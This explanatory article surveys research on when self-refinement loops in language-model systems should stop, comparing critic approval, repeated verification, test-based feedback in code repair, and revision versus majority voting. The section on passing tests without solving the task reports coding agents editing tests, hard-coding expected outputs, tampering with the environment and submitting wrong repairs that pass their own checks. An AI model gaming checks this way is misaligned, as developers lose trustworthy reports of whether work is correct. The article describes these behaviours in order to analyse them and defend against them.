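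The gain, whatever its true size, comes from choosing among drafts, not from deciding when to stop. Choosing means comparing drafts the loop already has, while stopping requires a prediction of whether another round will help. *When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) separates the two decisions for systems that repeatedly rewrite their own prompts or instructions. Its method tests each new version against the current one on the same validation questions. It stops when there is enough evidence that new versions no longer add at least one percentage point of accuracy. It then estimates when the useful improvements ended and returns the version in use just before that point.

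On SearchQA, a set of trivia questions, this method stopped after four of 40 planned rounds and returned the version from round 1, so the later rounds served only to show that it was time to stop. It used 91.6% fewer tokens than the full run, and its version scored 82.4% on new questions, compared with 82.0% for the version selected from the full run.

Yin and colleagues rely on validation questions with known answers, so their method can't judge an individual answer that nobody has checked. A loop without outside feedback can still separate the two decisions by keeping the first answer unless the critic objects to it and later approves a replacement. The safeguard in Thought-ICS worked in much the same way.

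### Repeated approval

If one approval is weak evidence, a developer can require several before stopping the loop. Two systems for mathematical proofs did this in 2025, and both did very well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students.

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a proof and improves it once. The same model then acts as a verifier and checks the proof step by step. It sorts any problems into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where a step may be true but lacks a proper reason. An optional review removes mistaken objections before the model revises the proof. The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes the verifier five times. If serious problems persist, it ends the attempt and can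 start again with a new proof.

With this pipeline, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved the first five of the six IMO 2025 problems and failed the last. MathArena, an outside group, had earlier let each model choose the best of 32 solutions, and the chosen solutions scored between 21% and 38%. MathArena also ran the pipeline on a university competition, where Gemini's score rose from 57.7% to 94.5%.

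These are large gains, but they don't show how much the five approvals contributed, because the pipeline also gave the models more room to think, detailed criticism and repeated fresh starts. Huang and Yang didn't measure the verifier's error rate. They report only their impression that it seldom missed a critical error and that a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model both to write proofs and to score them as 0, 0.5 or 1. In its ordinary mode, the model revises a proof until it gives the proof a perfect score or has made eight attempts. Before they trained it to assess itself, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

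For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times, which takes 4,096 checks before any revision. It then pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight of its reviews, preferably ones that found faults, and writes a new proof from each pair. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 of its checks, or after 16 iterations.

Human experts then marked the best proofs. The system solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems, four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (plus part of a fifth), and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues report that the proofs for fully solved problems passed all 64 checks, while on the others the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. So the rule seems to have separated complete proofs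 from incomplete ones quite well, although on only 24 problems and with a model trained for the purpose.

### Why five approvals are not five pieces of evidence

Suppose half of all answers are right, and a critic approves every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the checks were independent, a wrong answer would pass five of them with probability $0.3^5$, or about 0.24%. An answer with five approvals would then be right 99.8% of the time.

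But the checks aren't independent, because the same model reads the same answer each time. Some errors are easy for it to spot and others fit its own misconceptions. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, models this by giving every wrong answer its own chance $\alpha$ of passing a check. If $p$ is the share of answers that were right to begin with, the chance that an answer with $k$ approvals is right becomes

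$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]} ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]$ is the average chance that a wrong answer passes $k$ checks in a row. The table keeps the average of $\alpha$ at 30% and assumes a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer.

| Approvals | Right, if checks are independent | Right, if checks are correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
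| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

The first approval lowers the error rate equally in both columns, but later ones lower it less when the checks are correlated. Each check removes the errors that are easiest to catch, so those left for the next check are harder to catch. After five approvals, the error rate with correlated checks is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

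Repeated checks help less if the critic has a blind spot. Suppose there are 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, and the critic always approves 20 of the wrong ones and approves each of the other 80 one time in eight on each check. On average, the first check lets through 30 wrong answers and the second leaves about 21, but further checks can never remove the last 20. Even if every right answer passes, at most about 83% of the approved answers will be right.

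Han's results come from theory and simulated data, so the correlation of 0.3 is assumed, not measured. A developer can measure the real value by collecting the model's own wrong answers and having the critic check each one twice. If the critic approves 30% of them on any single check, 9% will pass both checks when the checks are independent, and about 15% when their correlation is 0.3.

Huang and Yang ran Gemini and Grok at a temperature of 0.1, which probably raises the correlation because it reduces the variation between repeated checks. Switching to other models helps only to a limited extent. *Checking the Checkers* found that a panel of nine frontier models provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Voting among five critiques helped Bohnet and colleagues on Blocksworld, but a vote corrects random slips and not errors that most of the voters share.

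Repeated checks also reject more correct answers. In the data from Yu and colleagues, the critic objected to about 8% of correct answers. If each check were independent, only 66% of correct answers would pass five checks. Under the same assumption, a rule that requires 64 approvals would reject a correct proof almost half the time, even if each check had only a 1% chance of a false alarm.

False alarms can make the approved answers less reliable as checks accumulate. Han gives a case where the critic accepts right answers 67% of the time and wrong ones 30% of the time on average, so the first check helps. But hardly any right answers are certain to pass each check, while some wrong ones almost always do. After enough checks, most of the answers that have passed every one are wrong. A developer using repeated approval should therefore test the exact number of approvals on problems with known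 answers rather than assume that more approvals are safer.

### The rules compared

The last column of the table lists what can go wrong even when the software applies the rule correctly.

| Rule | What it observes | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iteration cap | The number of rounds | Nothing beyond the rounds themselves | It runs too long on some questions and too briefly on others |
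| One approval | The critic's verdict | One critique per round | The critic approves wrong answers, or never approves |
| Stated confidence | A number the model gives with its answer | A few tokens | The number is nearly always high, or ranks answers wrongly |
| Unchanged answer | The difference between successive answers | With a patience window of two, at least two revisions | A stable answer can be wrong, and a small change in wording can reverse the answer |
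| Repeated approval | Several verdicts that must all be positive | Five checks in one system, 64 in another | Errors in a shared blind spot pass every check, and sound answers fail by chance |
| Voted approval | The majority among several verdicts | Several critiques per round | The voters share the same error |

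## How does feedback from an environment tell the loop to stop?

The loop can stop when an answer passes a check in the environment, such as a test suite, that doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of its own work. If the check works properly, every answer the loop accepts has the property checked, but it may still be wrong in other ways. For example, a web form that accepts only valid dates will still accept a valid date that is the wrong one. Even a check that covers the whole task can't guarantee that the model will ever produce an answer that passes.

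### What a pass proves

The table runs roughly from the weakest check to the strongest.

| Check | What a pass proves | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Valid format | The software can read the answer | Everything about its content |
| Successful execution | The action or program ran without an error | It may have done the wrong thing |
| Some tests passed | The program gives the expected results on those inputs | Its results on other inputs |
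| All stated constraints met | The answer obeys every rule in the request | Anything the request left out |
| Proof accepted by a proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms and definitions | The formal statement may not mean what its author intended |

The order is approximate, since passing a thorough test suite can prove more than satisfying a short list of constraints. A plan validator for Blocksworld belongs in the fourth row. In Blocksworld, the stated rules and goal are the whole problem, so a plan that passes is correct.

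Even a proof checker can accept a proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove a theorem about whole numbers but mistakenly formalises it with an assumption that no number satisfies. The checker will correctly accept a proof, but the theorem will be useless.

A test can also reject correct answers if it requires something the task didn't, and the loop then keeps revising them.

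### RCI's format check

Kim and colleagues' web agent can carry out five kinds of instruction: type text, press a key, choose an option from a list, move the mouse to an element, or click an element. Each kind has a regular expression, a pattern that software can compare with text. An instruction that matches none of the patterns does nothing.

Suppose the model proposes "open the email from Clarinda", a sensible step that matches none of the regular expressions. The prompt then continues with "This action does not match the regular expressions" and the start of a sentence that the model has to complete with an instruction that does match. The software repeats this until the action is executable, up to three times, the cap that worked best in tests. If the action still isn't executable, the agent fails the task immediately.

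The patterns ensure that a click has the right form, but not that it lands on the right button. In the dialog-box task, a revision replaced the correct click on "x" with a click on "OK". Both instructions were clicks on a page element, so either would have passed the format check.

Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of failure: actions the software can't execute, and tasks left unfinished even though every action ran. The format check addresses only the first. The second occurred in a game where the agent had to guess a digit, with feedback from the page after each guess. The agent planned to try every digit in order, whatever the page showed. In the run they print, it then typed a new guess without deleting the old one. Its instructions were all executable, but it won only 20% of the games.

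### Repairing programs with test results

In a code-repair loop, the pass-or-fail verdict from the tests determines when to stop, and details such as an error message or a wrong output give the model information for its next revision. The verdict has been useful in every experiment below, but how much the details help varies widely between models.

Early work found that models had trouble explaining their failures. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, tested CodeLlama-13B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that the gains from repair were often modest once they accounted for the compute it used. They then replaced the models' own explanations of the errors. Explanations from a stronger model helped weaker ones, and explanations from experienced programmers increased the number of programs GPT-4 repaired by a factor of 1.58.

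More recent models do better with only the error message. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) allowed seven models up to four repairs per problem. These are the percentages that four of the models solved on MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

| Model | First attempt | After one repair | After two | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.6 | 66.9 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.7 | 86.4 | 89.5 | 90.7 |
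| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | 86.8 | 91.8 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.5 | 85.2 | 89.1 | 92.2 |

All seven models improved on both MBPP and HumanEval, a similar benchmark, and Arimbur calls self-repair a universal improvement strategy. But the same tests stopped the loop and scored the programs. A program that passed was never revised again, so the score couldn't fall, as with answer-key stopping. The size of the gains is therefore more informative than the fact that every model gained.

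On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of the programs that used an undefined name and 66% of those with invalid syntax, but only 45% of those that ran and gave a wrong result. When a program gives a wrong result, the model has to find the fault itself, whereas an error message about an undefined name almost identifies the faulty line.

### Is it the test output or the extra attempt?

Comparing a retry with the first attempt can't show whether the test output helped, because the retry might have succeeded without it. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) separated the effect of the test output from the effect of retrying, using small versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 MBPP problems with extra tests. Every condition allowed up to eight retries and stopped at the first program that passed, and only the text in the retry prompt differed.

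| What the model saw besides the task | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

The smallest model solved 56.6% of the problems on the first attempt, so repair with test output seems to add 12.2 points. Fresh attempts added 18.3 points. At all three model sizes, showing the model the test output made no measurable difference compared with only telling it that its attempt had failed. Fresh attempts also used the fewest output tokens.

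Verma attributes the penalty to models sticking too closely to their failed programs. Between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt when the model could see it, compared with 2–14% when it couldn't. The penalty was larger for models with worse first attempts, which makes sense if the harm comes from starting with a bad program.

In İşcan's placebo experiment, facts from running the program improved repair only enough to match fresh attempts. Neither study gives a reason to prefer repair for models this small.

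Larger models may get more from the details in feedback. Arimbur compared repair with five independent samples on HumanEval's 164 problems. Llama 3.1 8B did better with independent samples (79.9% against 76.8%), Qwen3 32B tied, and Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%). The difference for the 70B model is only four problems, and the two methods used different temperatures.

Arimbur also reports that repair used less than half as many tokens on the 70B model, 112,000 against 231,000. That comparison looks unfair because repair stopped at the first success, whereas the other method appears to have generated all five samples for every problem. If the other method had also stopped at the first success, it would have needed around 240 samples instead of 820. At the same average length, that is roughly 70,000 tokens, fewer than repair used.

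In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), independent attempts also beat successive revisions. They did so consistently on competitive programming problems for Gemini 2.5 Flash and two smaller reasoning models, even when the revision prompt included errors from running the code.

For frontier models, the answer seems to depend on the model. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared five independent attempts with five successive ones, where the model received feedback after each failure. On 40 problems from HumanEval Pro, a more demanding version of HumanEval, the best and worst of four models were 10.8 points apart with independent attempts and 51.7 points apart when they received details of the failed tests. A developer who plans to run a repair loop should therefore test candidate models in one. Choosing a model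 by its independent attempts on ten sample problems would have led to one that solved, on average, 70.8% of new problems in the loop. Using a three-attempt loop on the sample instead raised that to 96.8%, and the trial cost slightly less.

Yen and colleagues also describe two ways in which revisions fail. Some models resubmit the same attempt unchanged. Others address all the feedback but break a requirement that the previous version met. Because of this second failure, the software has to rerun every check after each revision. A loop that reruns only the failed checks could stop on a program that now fails a check it used to pass.

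### Exact feedback without success

In most of these experiments, a failed repair could be the fault of the feedback. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, removed that possibility by choosing tasks where software can list every remaining fault. There were three kinds:

- Exact length: write a text with exactly the requested number of words that also contains certain words or phrases.
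- Lexical: use given words, in some cases at set positions or at the ends of sentences.
- Compositional: write a set number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within a length range.

After each draft, the model received a full report. For a length task, this included the current word count, the target, how many words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. The same rules produced the report and determined whether a draft succeeded. The loop ended when a draft met every constraint, or after eight revisions. Jiang and colleagues ran 19 models on 480 cases of each kind, for 27,360 runs in all. The table gives the percentage of first drafts that succeeded, and of runs that succeeded within eight revisions.

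| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.8 → 70.1 | 44.8 → 54.8 | 77.1 → 97.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 |
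| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 |

The loop failed in about 44% of all runs. The two best models almost always succeeded, so exact feedback can be enough, but a model's size and release date don't reliably predict whether it can use that feedback. For example, Llama 3.1 8B beat the much newer Qwen3.7 Plus by 36 points on length.

When Jiang and colleagues gave models identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B still finished 42.5 to 77.1 points ahead of three other models of similar size, so better first drafts don't explain the differences. Some models didn't make the requested change. In the report, one Qwen3 model was asked for anything from ten fewer words to 20 more, and its median response left the word count unchanged.

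Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, repeated an earlier draft exactly, and more than half ended by repeating one draft or a short cycle of drafts.

### Does earlier dialogue keep the loop stuck?

One possible cause of the repetition is that the conversation fills up with old drafts, which the model may copy. To test this, Jiang and colleagues took length tasks on which a model had started to repeat itself and continued each one twice, once with the whole conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and its report. Both continuations had the same draft, report and number of revisions left.

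Without the earlier dialogue, Llama 3.1 8B was 42.2 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B was 49.2 points more likely. Their edits also moved towards the target length more often. But the final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for Llama, to 21.7%, and by 5.0 points for GLM, to 8.3%.

On the other two kinds of task, the effect varied in direction as well as size. Across the nine combinations of model and task, clearing the conversation changed the chance of writing something new by between −60.6 and +36.0 points. The change in final success stayed between −1.4 and +6.2 points in all but one combination, which had only 11 cases. Clearing the conversation is therefore worth trying when a loop gets stuck, but a developer shouldn't expect it to make most stuck runs succeed.

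### Why a perfect check still needs a cap

Jiang and colleagues also took 144 runs that had failed after eight revisions and let them continue to 32 revisions. Twelve succeeded, ten of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 113 were still failing at the end, and 19 filled the model's context window. If the loops had stopped only when every constraint was met, most of them would have gone on indefinitely, even though the check never made a mistake.

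The right cap on revisions depends on the task. Between the fourth and eighth revisions, DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 29 points on the length task, while no model gained more than four points on the compositional tasks. Repeated drafts are also a useful signal for when to stop. Among length runs that were still unsuccessful after four revisions, runs with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after Jiang and colleagues adjusted for how far the draft was from the target. This is a correlation, and counting words isn't multi-step reasoning, so developers should measure the pattern on their own task before relying on it.

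The loop also needs a rule for which answer to return when it reaches the cap. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) includes a loop for programming problems that an online judge scores from 0 to 100. The model receives a one-line result, such as a wrong answer on the first test case with a score of 0. The loop stops at 100 points or after eight further submissions, and it keeps the highest-scoring submission instead of the last one.

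### How people end coding-agent loops

Coding agents already run tests and revise their work by themselves. In mid-2026, programmers began to publish instructions for a second, outer loop that gives an agent a goal, checks the result and decides whether to send the agent back to work. In *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, Macedo (2026) classified fifty sets of these instructions from a public collection by hand.

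The main check was deterministic, such as a test or a program's exit code, in 25 of the loops, and a fixed rule, such as a style checker, in 10. Another 11 relied on a model's judgement, 3 on slower evidence from actual use or deployment, and 1 on a person. Macedo also found that 74% of the loops have named end states and 66% have a goal that software can verify. A person has to start 78% of them.

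Macedo's advice about stopping goes further than these counts:

- Judge every round by the same fixed criteria, so that the results are comparable.
- Require several successes in a row, not a single pass.
- Stop when the loop makes no progress or uses up its budget, and not after an arbitrary number of rounds.
- Give each ending a name, such as success, blocked, stalled or exhausted, and never record an error or an empty budget as success.

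One of Macedo's examples is a loop that adds tests to a program with the goal of covering all its code. The loop stops when it reaches full coverage (success), after two rounds without progress (stalled), or when it reaches a maximum number of turns (exhausted).

The survey of fifty loops doesn't show how well this advice works, or how many of the loops follow each part of it. Macedo read the instructions without running them, and one public collection may not represent what most programmers do. The recommendations are based on research into related systems.

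The advice on repeated successes applies to a deterministic test only if the program or the inputs change between runs. Otherwise the test gives the same result every time, so repeating it adds no evidence.

### Passing the tests without solving the task

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that recognises prime numbers and supplies two tests: 7 is prime and 8 isn't. A function that calls every odd number prime passes both, and so does one that hard-codes the two expected answers. The loop stops on either, though the first is probably an honest mistake and the second is a cheat.

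Coding agents often stop when a program passes the tests they chose to run, even though it is still wrong. In *To Run or Not to Run*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 200 real software faults from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose official tests decide whether a repair works. The agents could run code and choose their own tests. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, between 81% and 100% of the failed repairs had passed the agent's own checks.

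In the same study, Claude Code repaired 64% of the faults when it could run the project's code. When it couldn't, it repaired 63% and used 56% fewer tokens. Running the code made little difference partly because an agent has no reason to change a faulty repair that already passes its tests. In contrast, only 11% of the failed repairs by the third agent, OpenCode with the older Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had passed its own checks, so it usually had evidence of a fault but still couldn't fix it.

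An agent's decision to submit its work is no better as a signal. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models each attempted 50 SWE-bench tasks five times. On 33 of the tasks, Llama 4 Maverick submitted a repair all five times and none worked. GPT-5 did the same on 19 tasks.

Tests that a model writes for its own program are especially weak evidence that the program is correct. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes them as noisy and prone to passing the faulty code they were written alongside. A model that has misread the task can repeat the error in both the program and its tests.

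Agents can also exploit the check. Macedo lists the familiar methods: editing the test instead of the program, writing the expected outputs directly into the code, and tampering with the environment. Prompts that forbid these methods reduce their use but don't eliminate it. Software can at least block changes to the test files, which prevents the first.

The usual remedy for both mistakes and cheating is to withhold some tests. *SWE-AGI* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build whole programs from written specifications, gives the agent 10% of the tests to work with. A task counts as passed only if the finished program also passes every hidden test. An agent therefore can't pass by writing the visible answers into the code, and the many extra tests are more likely to expose a misunderstanding.

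Hidden tests lose some of their value when a loop uses them repeatedly. Agents in *SWE-AGI* can keep submitting until the hidden tests pass, so they learn from each rejection that something is still wrong, and the hidden tests become part of the stopping rule. For an independent check, a developer can use only the visible tests to decide when the loop stops, then run the hidden tests once. If the program fails and goes back into the loop, the next independent check needs new hidden tests.

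## Is it better to revise an answer or to sample new ones?

On problems with a short final answer, majority voting over new answers usually does at least as well as revising one answer with the same compute. Revision can compete when it corrects more answers than it makes wrong, and it seems to work best when combined with sampling. Most of the evidence comes from small open models on mathematics, and the ranking can depend on how researchers measure compute.

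### What counts as the same budget?

Two rounds of written critique and revision take five model calls, including the first answer, so a single direct answer is too weak a baseline. In tests by Huang and colleagues, this five-call loop lowered GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K. With an earlier release of the same model, a majority vote over only three answers raised the score from 76.7% to 82.5%.

Huang and colleagues used that earlier release to compare voting with debate, in which three copies of the model read each other's answers and respond. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%, a difference of about 69 questions out of 1,319. They concluded that debate's gains over a single answer came from having several answers, not from the criticism.

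Counting responses is only one way to match budgets. Take the token counts from the earlier cost example: 100 for the question, 300 for each answer and 200 for each critique. Two explicit rounds then cost as much as the following numbers of new answers:

| Measure | Loop | One new answer | New answers at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Tokens written | 1,300 | 300 | 4.3 |
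| Tokens read and written | 3,400 | 400 | 8.5 |
| Tokens written one after another | 1,300 | 300 | 4 batches, each as large as the hardware allows |

Computation roughly follows the third row, because a model does about the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether it reads or writes it. Waiting time follows the last row, because a model can read many tokens at once but normally writes them one by one. If the loop scored 82%, a vote over five answers 81% and a vote over eight 83%, the loop would score higher than the vote with the same number of calls but lower than the vote with the same amount of computation.

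### Self-Refine against voting

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several methods with voting on 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH500. The model wrote 16 independent answers to each question. Mirzaei drew repeatedly from these answers to find how accurate voting would be with any number of answers up to 16, and could then compare each method with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

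Three rounds of Self-Refine with small Qwen2.5 models took seven calls and produced about as much text as five or six independent answers.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Self-Refine | Vote at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 72.0% | 72.0% | 78.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH500 | 47.3% | 47.3% | 53.6% |
| 3B, GSM8K | 83.3% | 83.3% | 88.1% |
| 3B, MATH500 | 61.3% | 58.7% | 63.7% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 88.7% | 88.7% | 92.3% |
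| 7B, MATH500 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 73.0% |

Voting did better than Self-Refine in all six settings, and three of the differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In five settings, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as one direct answer, so its extra calls neither raised nor lowered the score.

Debate also scored 2.3 to 5.6 points below voting in all four settings where Mirzaei tried it, although none of those differences was significant after the correction. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens, which favours revision and debate because both also require processing earlier text again.

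### A gain that took 104 calls

*Refining Over Resampling* appears to show the opposite. Bilal and colleagues revised eight answers over four rounds before voting, and compared the result with a vote on eight unrevised answers. With revision, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 79.0% to 81.6%, or 13 more problems out of 500.

The plain vote takes eight calls, and the refined one takes 104, because each round adds three calls per answer.

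To account for the cost, the paper divides the gain in accuracy by the extra computation, measured in TFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). These are the results against voting, averaged over five benchmarks:

| Model | Gain in points | Extra TFLOPs | Points per 1,000 extra TFLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.56 | 2,624 | 2.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.46 | 728 | 17.10 |
| Ministral-8B | 7.42 | 2,184 | 3.40 |
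| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.46 | 3,257 | 1.37 |

The last column is positive whenever the method that uses more computation is more accurate, so it can't show whether more votes would have been a better use of that computation. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the methods at equal budgets. The computation figures also look inconsistent. If each sampled answer takes as much computation as the single direct answer, refinement used 21 to 34 times as much as voting for three of the models, but only about six times as much for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The sixfold figure is hard to reconcile with refinement making 13 times as many calls, most of which have to reread a solution.

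The paper also varies the number of answers and rounds on 40 AMC questions and finds no steady benefit from more of either. Ministral-8B did best with eight answers and two rounds, which scored 45.0% and took 56 calls. Ten answers and five rounds took 160 calls and scored 37.5%. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the variation. The paper is also missing a comparison with a vote over 56 or 160 unrevised answers.

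*Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same researchers, helps to fill the gap. It reports results for plain voting on MATH500 with the same Qwen2.5-Math-7B model. At the smallest budget, about 25 answers, voting scored 83.2%. This is higher than the 81.6% from 104 calls, though the prompts and output limits may have differed.

The earlier paper's most dramatic result, a rise from 29.4% to 58.0% on MATH500 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably reflects a poor baseline. Mirzaei's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 58.0% on 150 of the same problems with a vote over eight unrevised answers.

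### Equal computation, unequal waiting

The later method, Adaptive Replay Refinement (ARR), splits its budget between revising answers and sampling new ones. It starts with four answers and revises each with a fixed prompt at temperature 0. If a revision repeats the answer word for word, another round would too, so ARR stops revising that answer and samples a new one. At the end it takes a vote.

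With Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 800 TFLOPs per question, ARR and plain voting both scored 84.6% on MATH500. They also tied, within the noise, on AMC and AIME 2024. Plain voting was better on OlympiadBench and AIME 2025, by up to 7.3 points. ARR had fewer votes to count, about 15 per question on MATH500 compared with 93 for plain voting, because revision used much of its compute.

However, ARR was faster than voting and equally accurate on part of MATH500 at half that budget, taking a median of 78.5 seconds per question on one processor, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting. ARR can check unchanged text in blocks, whereas voting has to write every answer from scratch. When Bilal and colleagues instead limited the number of steps each method could run in sequence, the two were again equally accurate on MATH500, but voting used less than half as much computation as ARR.

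The speed advantage depends on the hardware. The roughly 90 answers used for voting were generated four at a time. A server that could generate them all at once would finish in little more than the time the longest answer takes.

Whether ARR beat voting depended largely on how many answers revision fixed and how many it broke. Bilal and colleagues measured "net repair", the number of answers fixed minus the number broken, divided by the number of revisions. In the notation used earlier, this is $(1-p)f - pb$. Net repair correlated with ARR's lead over voting at 0.76. ARR led by an average of 1.3 points where net repair was above 0.25%, and voting led by an average of 8.7 points where it was negative. On LiveBench, which includes logic and spatial puzzles, voting beat ARR with all five models tested, by up to 20.4 points.

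A variant of ARR with a written critique scored 1.5 points lower than ARR on MATH500 at the same budget. It corrected 244 wrong answers and made 258 correct ones wrong, whereas ARR's direct revisions corrected 663 and made 357 wrong. The benefit of critique in the earlier paper therefore doesn't seem to extend to every method.

### The case for revising

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, report much better results for revision. They tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond with three, six or nine answers. In one condition, the model wrote the answers independently. In the other, it continued each step from the previous reasoning, and a vote over the steps gave the final answer. The sequential method won in 43 of 45 comparisons. In the most extreme case, Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% on AIME 2025 with six steps and 30.0% with six independent answers.

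To match the budgets, each independent answer and each sequential step could use up to 4,096 tokens, which may be unfair to the independent answers. If a hard problem needs 6,000 tokens of working, an independent attempt runs out of tokens before reaching an answer, and six such attempts produce no answers to vote on. The sequential method can finish the work in its second step, and its prompt begins "Wait, continue your analysis". The gaps were largest for the two Qwen3 models on AIME, where long solutions are likely.

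The scores aren't entirely consistent either. GPT-OSS-20B with six steps on AIME 2025 scores 60.0% in the main comparison but at most 50.0% in another table under any of the seven voting rules. The independent answers score 46.7%.

Another test by Sharma and Chopra is more convincing. They made Qwen3-30B use its whole budget on each GPQA-Diamond question, with budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Sequential reasoning led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. This is only one model and one benchmark, but a lead that persists as the budget grows is harder to explain by output limits alone. Sharma and Chopra also acknowledge that sequential steps mean a longer wait.

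*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) finds that, with the same token budget and starting point, successive refinement can also beat independent attempts when models search for new solutions to open-ended problems. But the best way to set up the refinement differed for each pairing of task and model, so a developer would have to find it by trial, which requires a separate budget and a way to score the results.

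### Why the two methods fail differently

A new sample doesn't start from the first answer's error, but the same model may well repeat it. Voting over several samples picks the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time. A vote over five samples is then right 68% of the time, and adding more samples raises that toward 100%. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, a vote over five is right 32% of the time, and adding more samples lowers that further.

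Revision can change which answer is most common. If each round fixes a wrong answer 30% of the time and breaks a right one 10% of the time, the chance of being right approaches $0.3/(0.3+0.1) = 75\%$, even if it starts at 40%. A vote over five such answers would be right about 90% of the time, provided they came from separate first attempts. If the two rates were reversed, revision would make voting fail on a question it could have solved.

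Bilal and colleagues give an example from MATH500. The question asks what shape this equation describes:

$$\left(\frac{x}{2} - 3\right)^2 + y^2 = 10 .$$

The equation describes an ellipse, since multiplying by four gives $(x-6)^2 + 4y^2 = 40$, but it looks like a circle. Among 61 independent answers, "circle" won by 34 votes to 27. One of ARR's answers began as "circle" and stayed that way for two revisions. By then, its working included the correct equation, labeled as an ellipse, but the final line was still "circle". The third revision kept the working and corrected the final line. After revision, "ellipse" won the vote by 13 to 5.

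*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* describes a counting problem that Qwen3-14B attempted repeatedly with its earlier solutions in the prompt. Its seventh and eighth attempts used the same faulty shortcut and gave the same wrong answer, 147 instead of 735.

That study, from Google DeepMind, tested three explanations for why independent samples usually beat successive ones. The first was that only the independent samples were put to a vote, but putting the successive answers to a vote as well didn't close the gap. The second was that long prompts make the model less accurate, but adding up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code to the prompt did no harm. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of programming problems without the code and 63.2% with the most code.

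The evidence favoured the third explanation, that earlier answers make the model less likely to explore alternatives. Successive solutions resembled each other more than independent ones did, and the models wrote much less reasoning when previous attempts were in their context. On AIME 2025, "Please re-answer" worked better than a prompt almost identical to RCI's.

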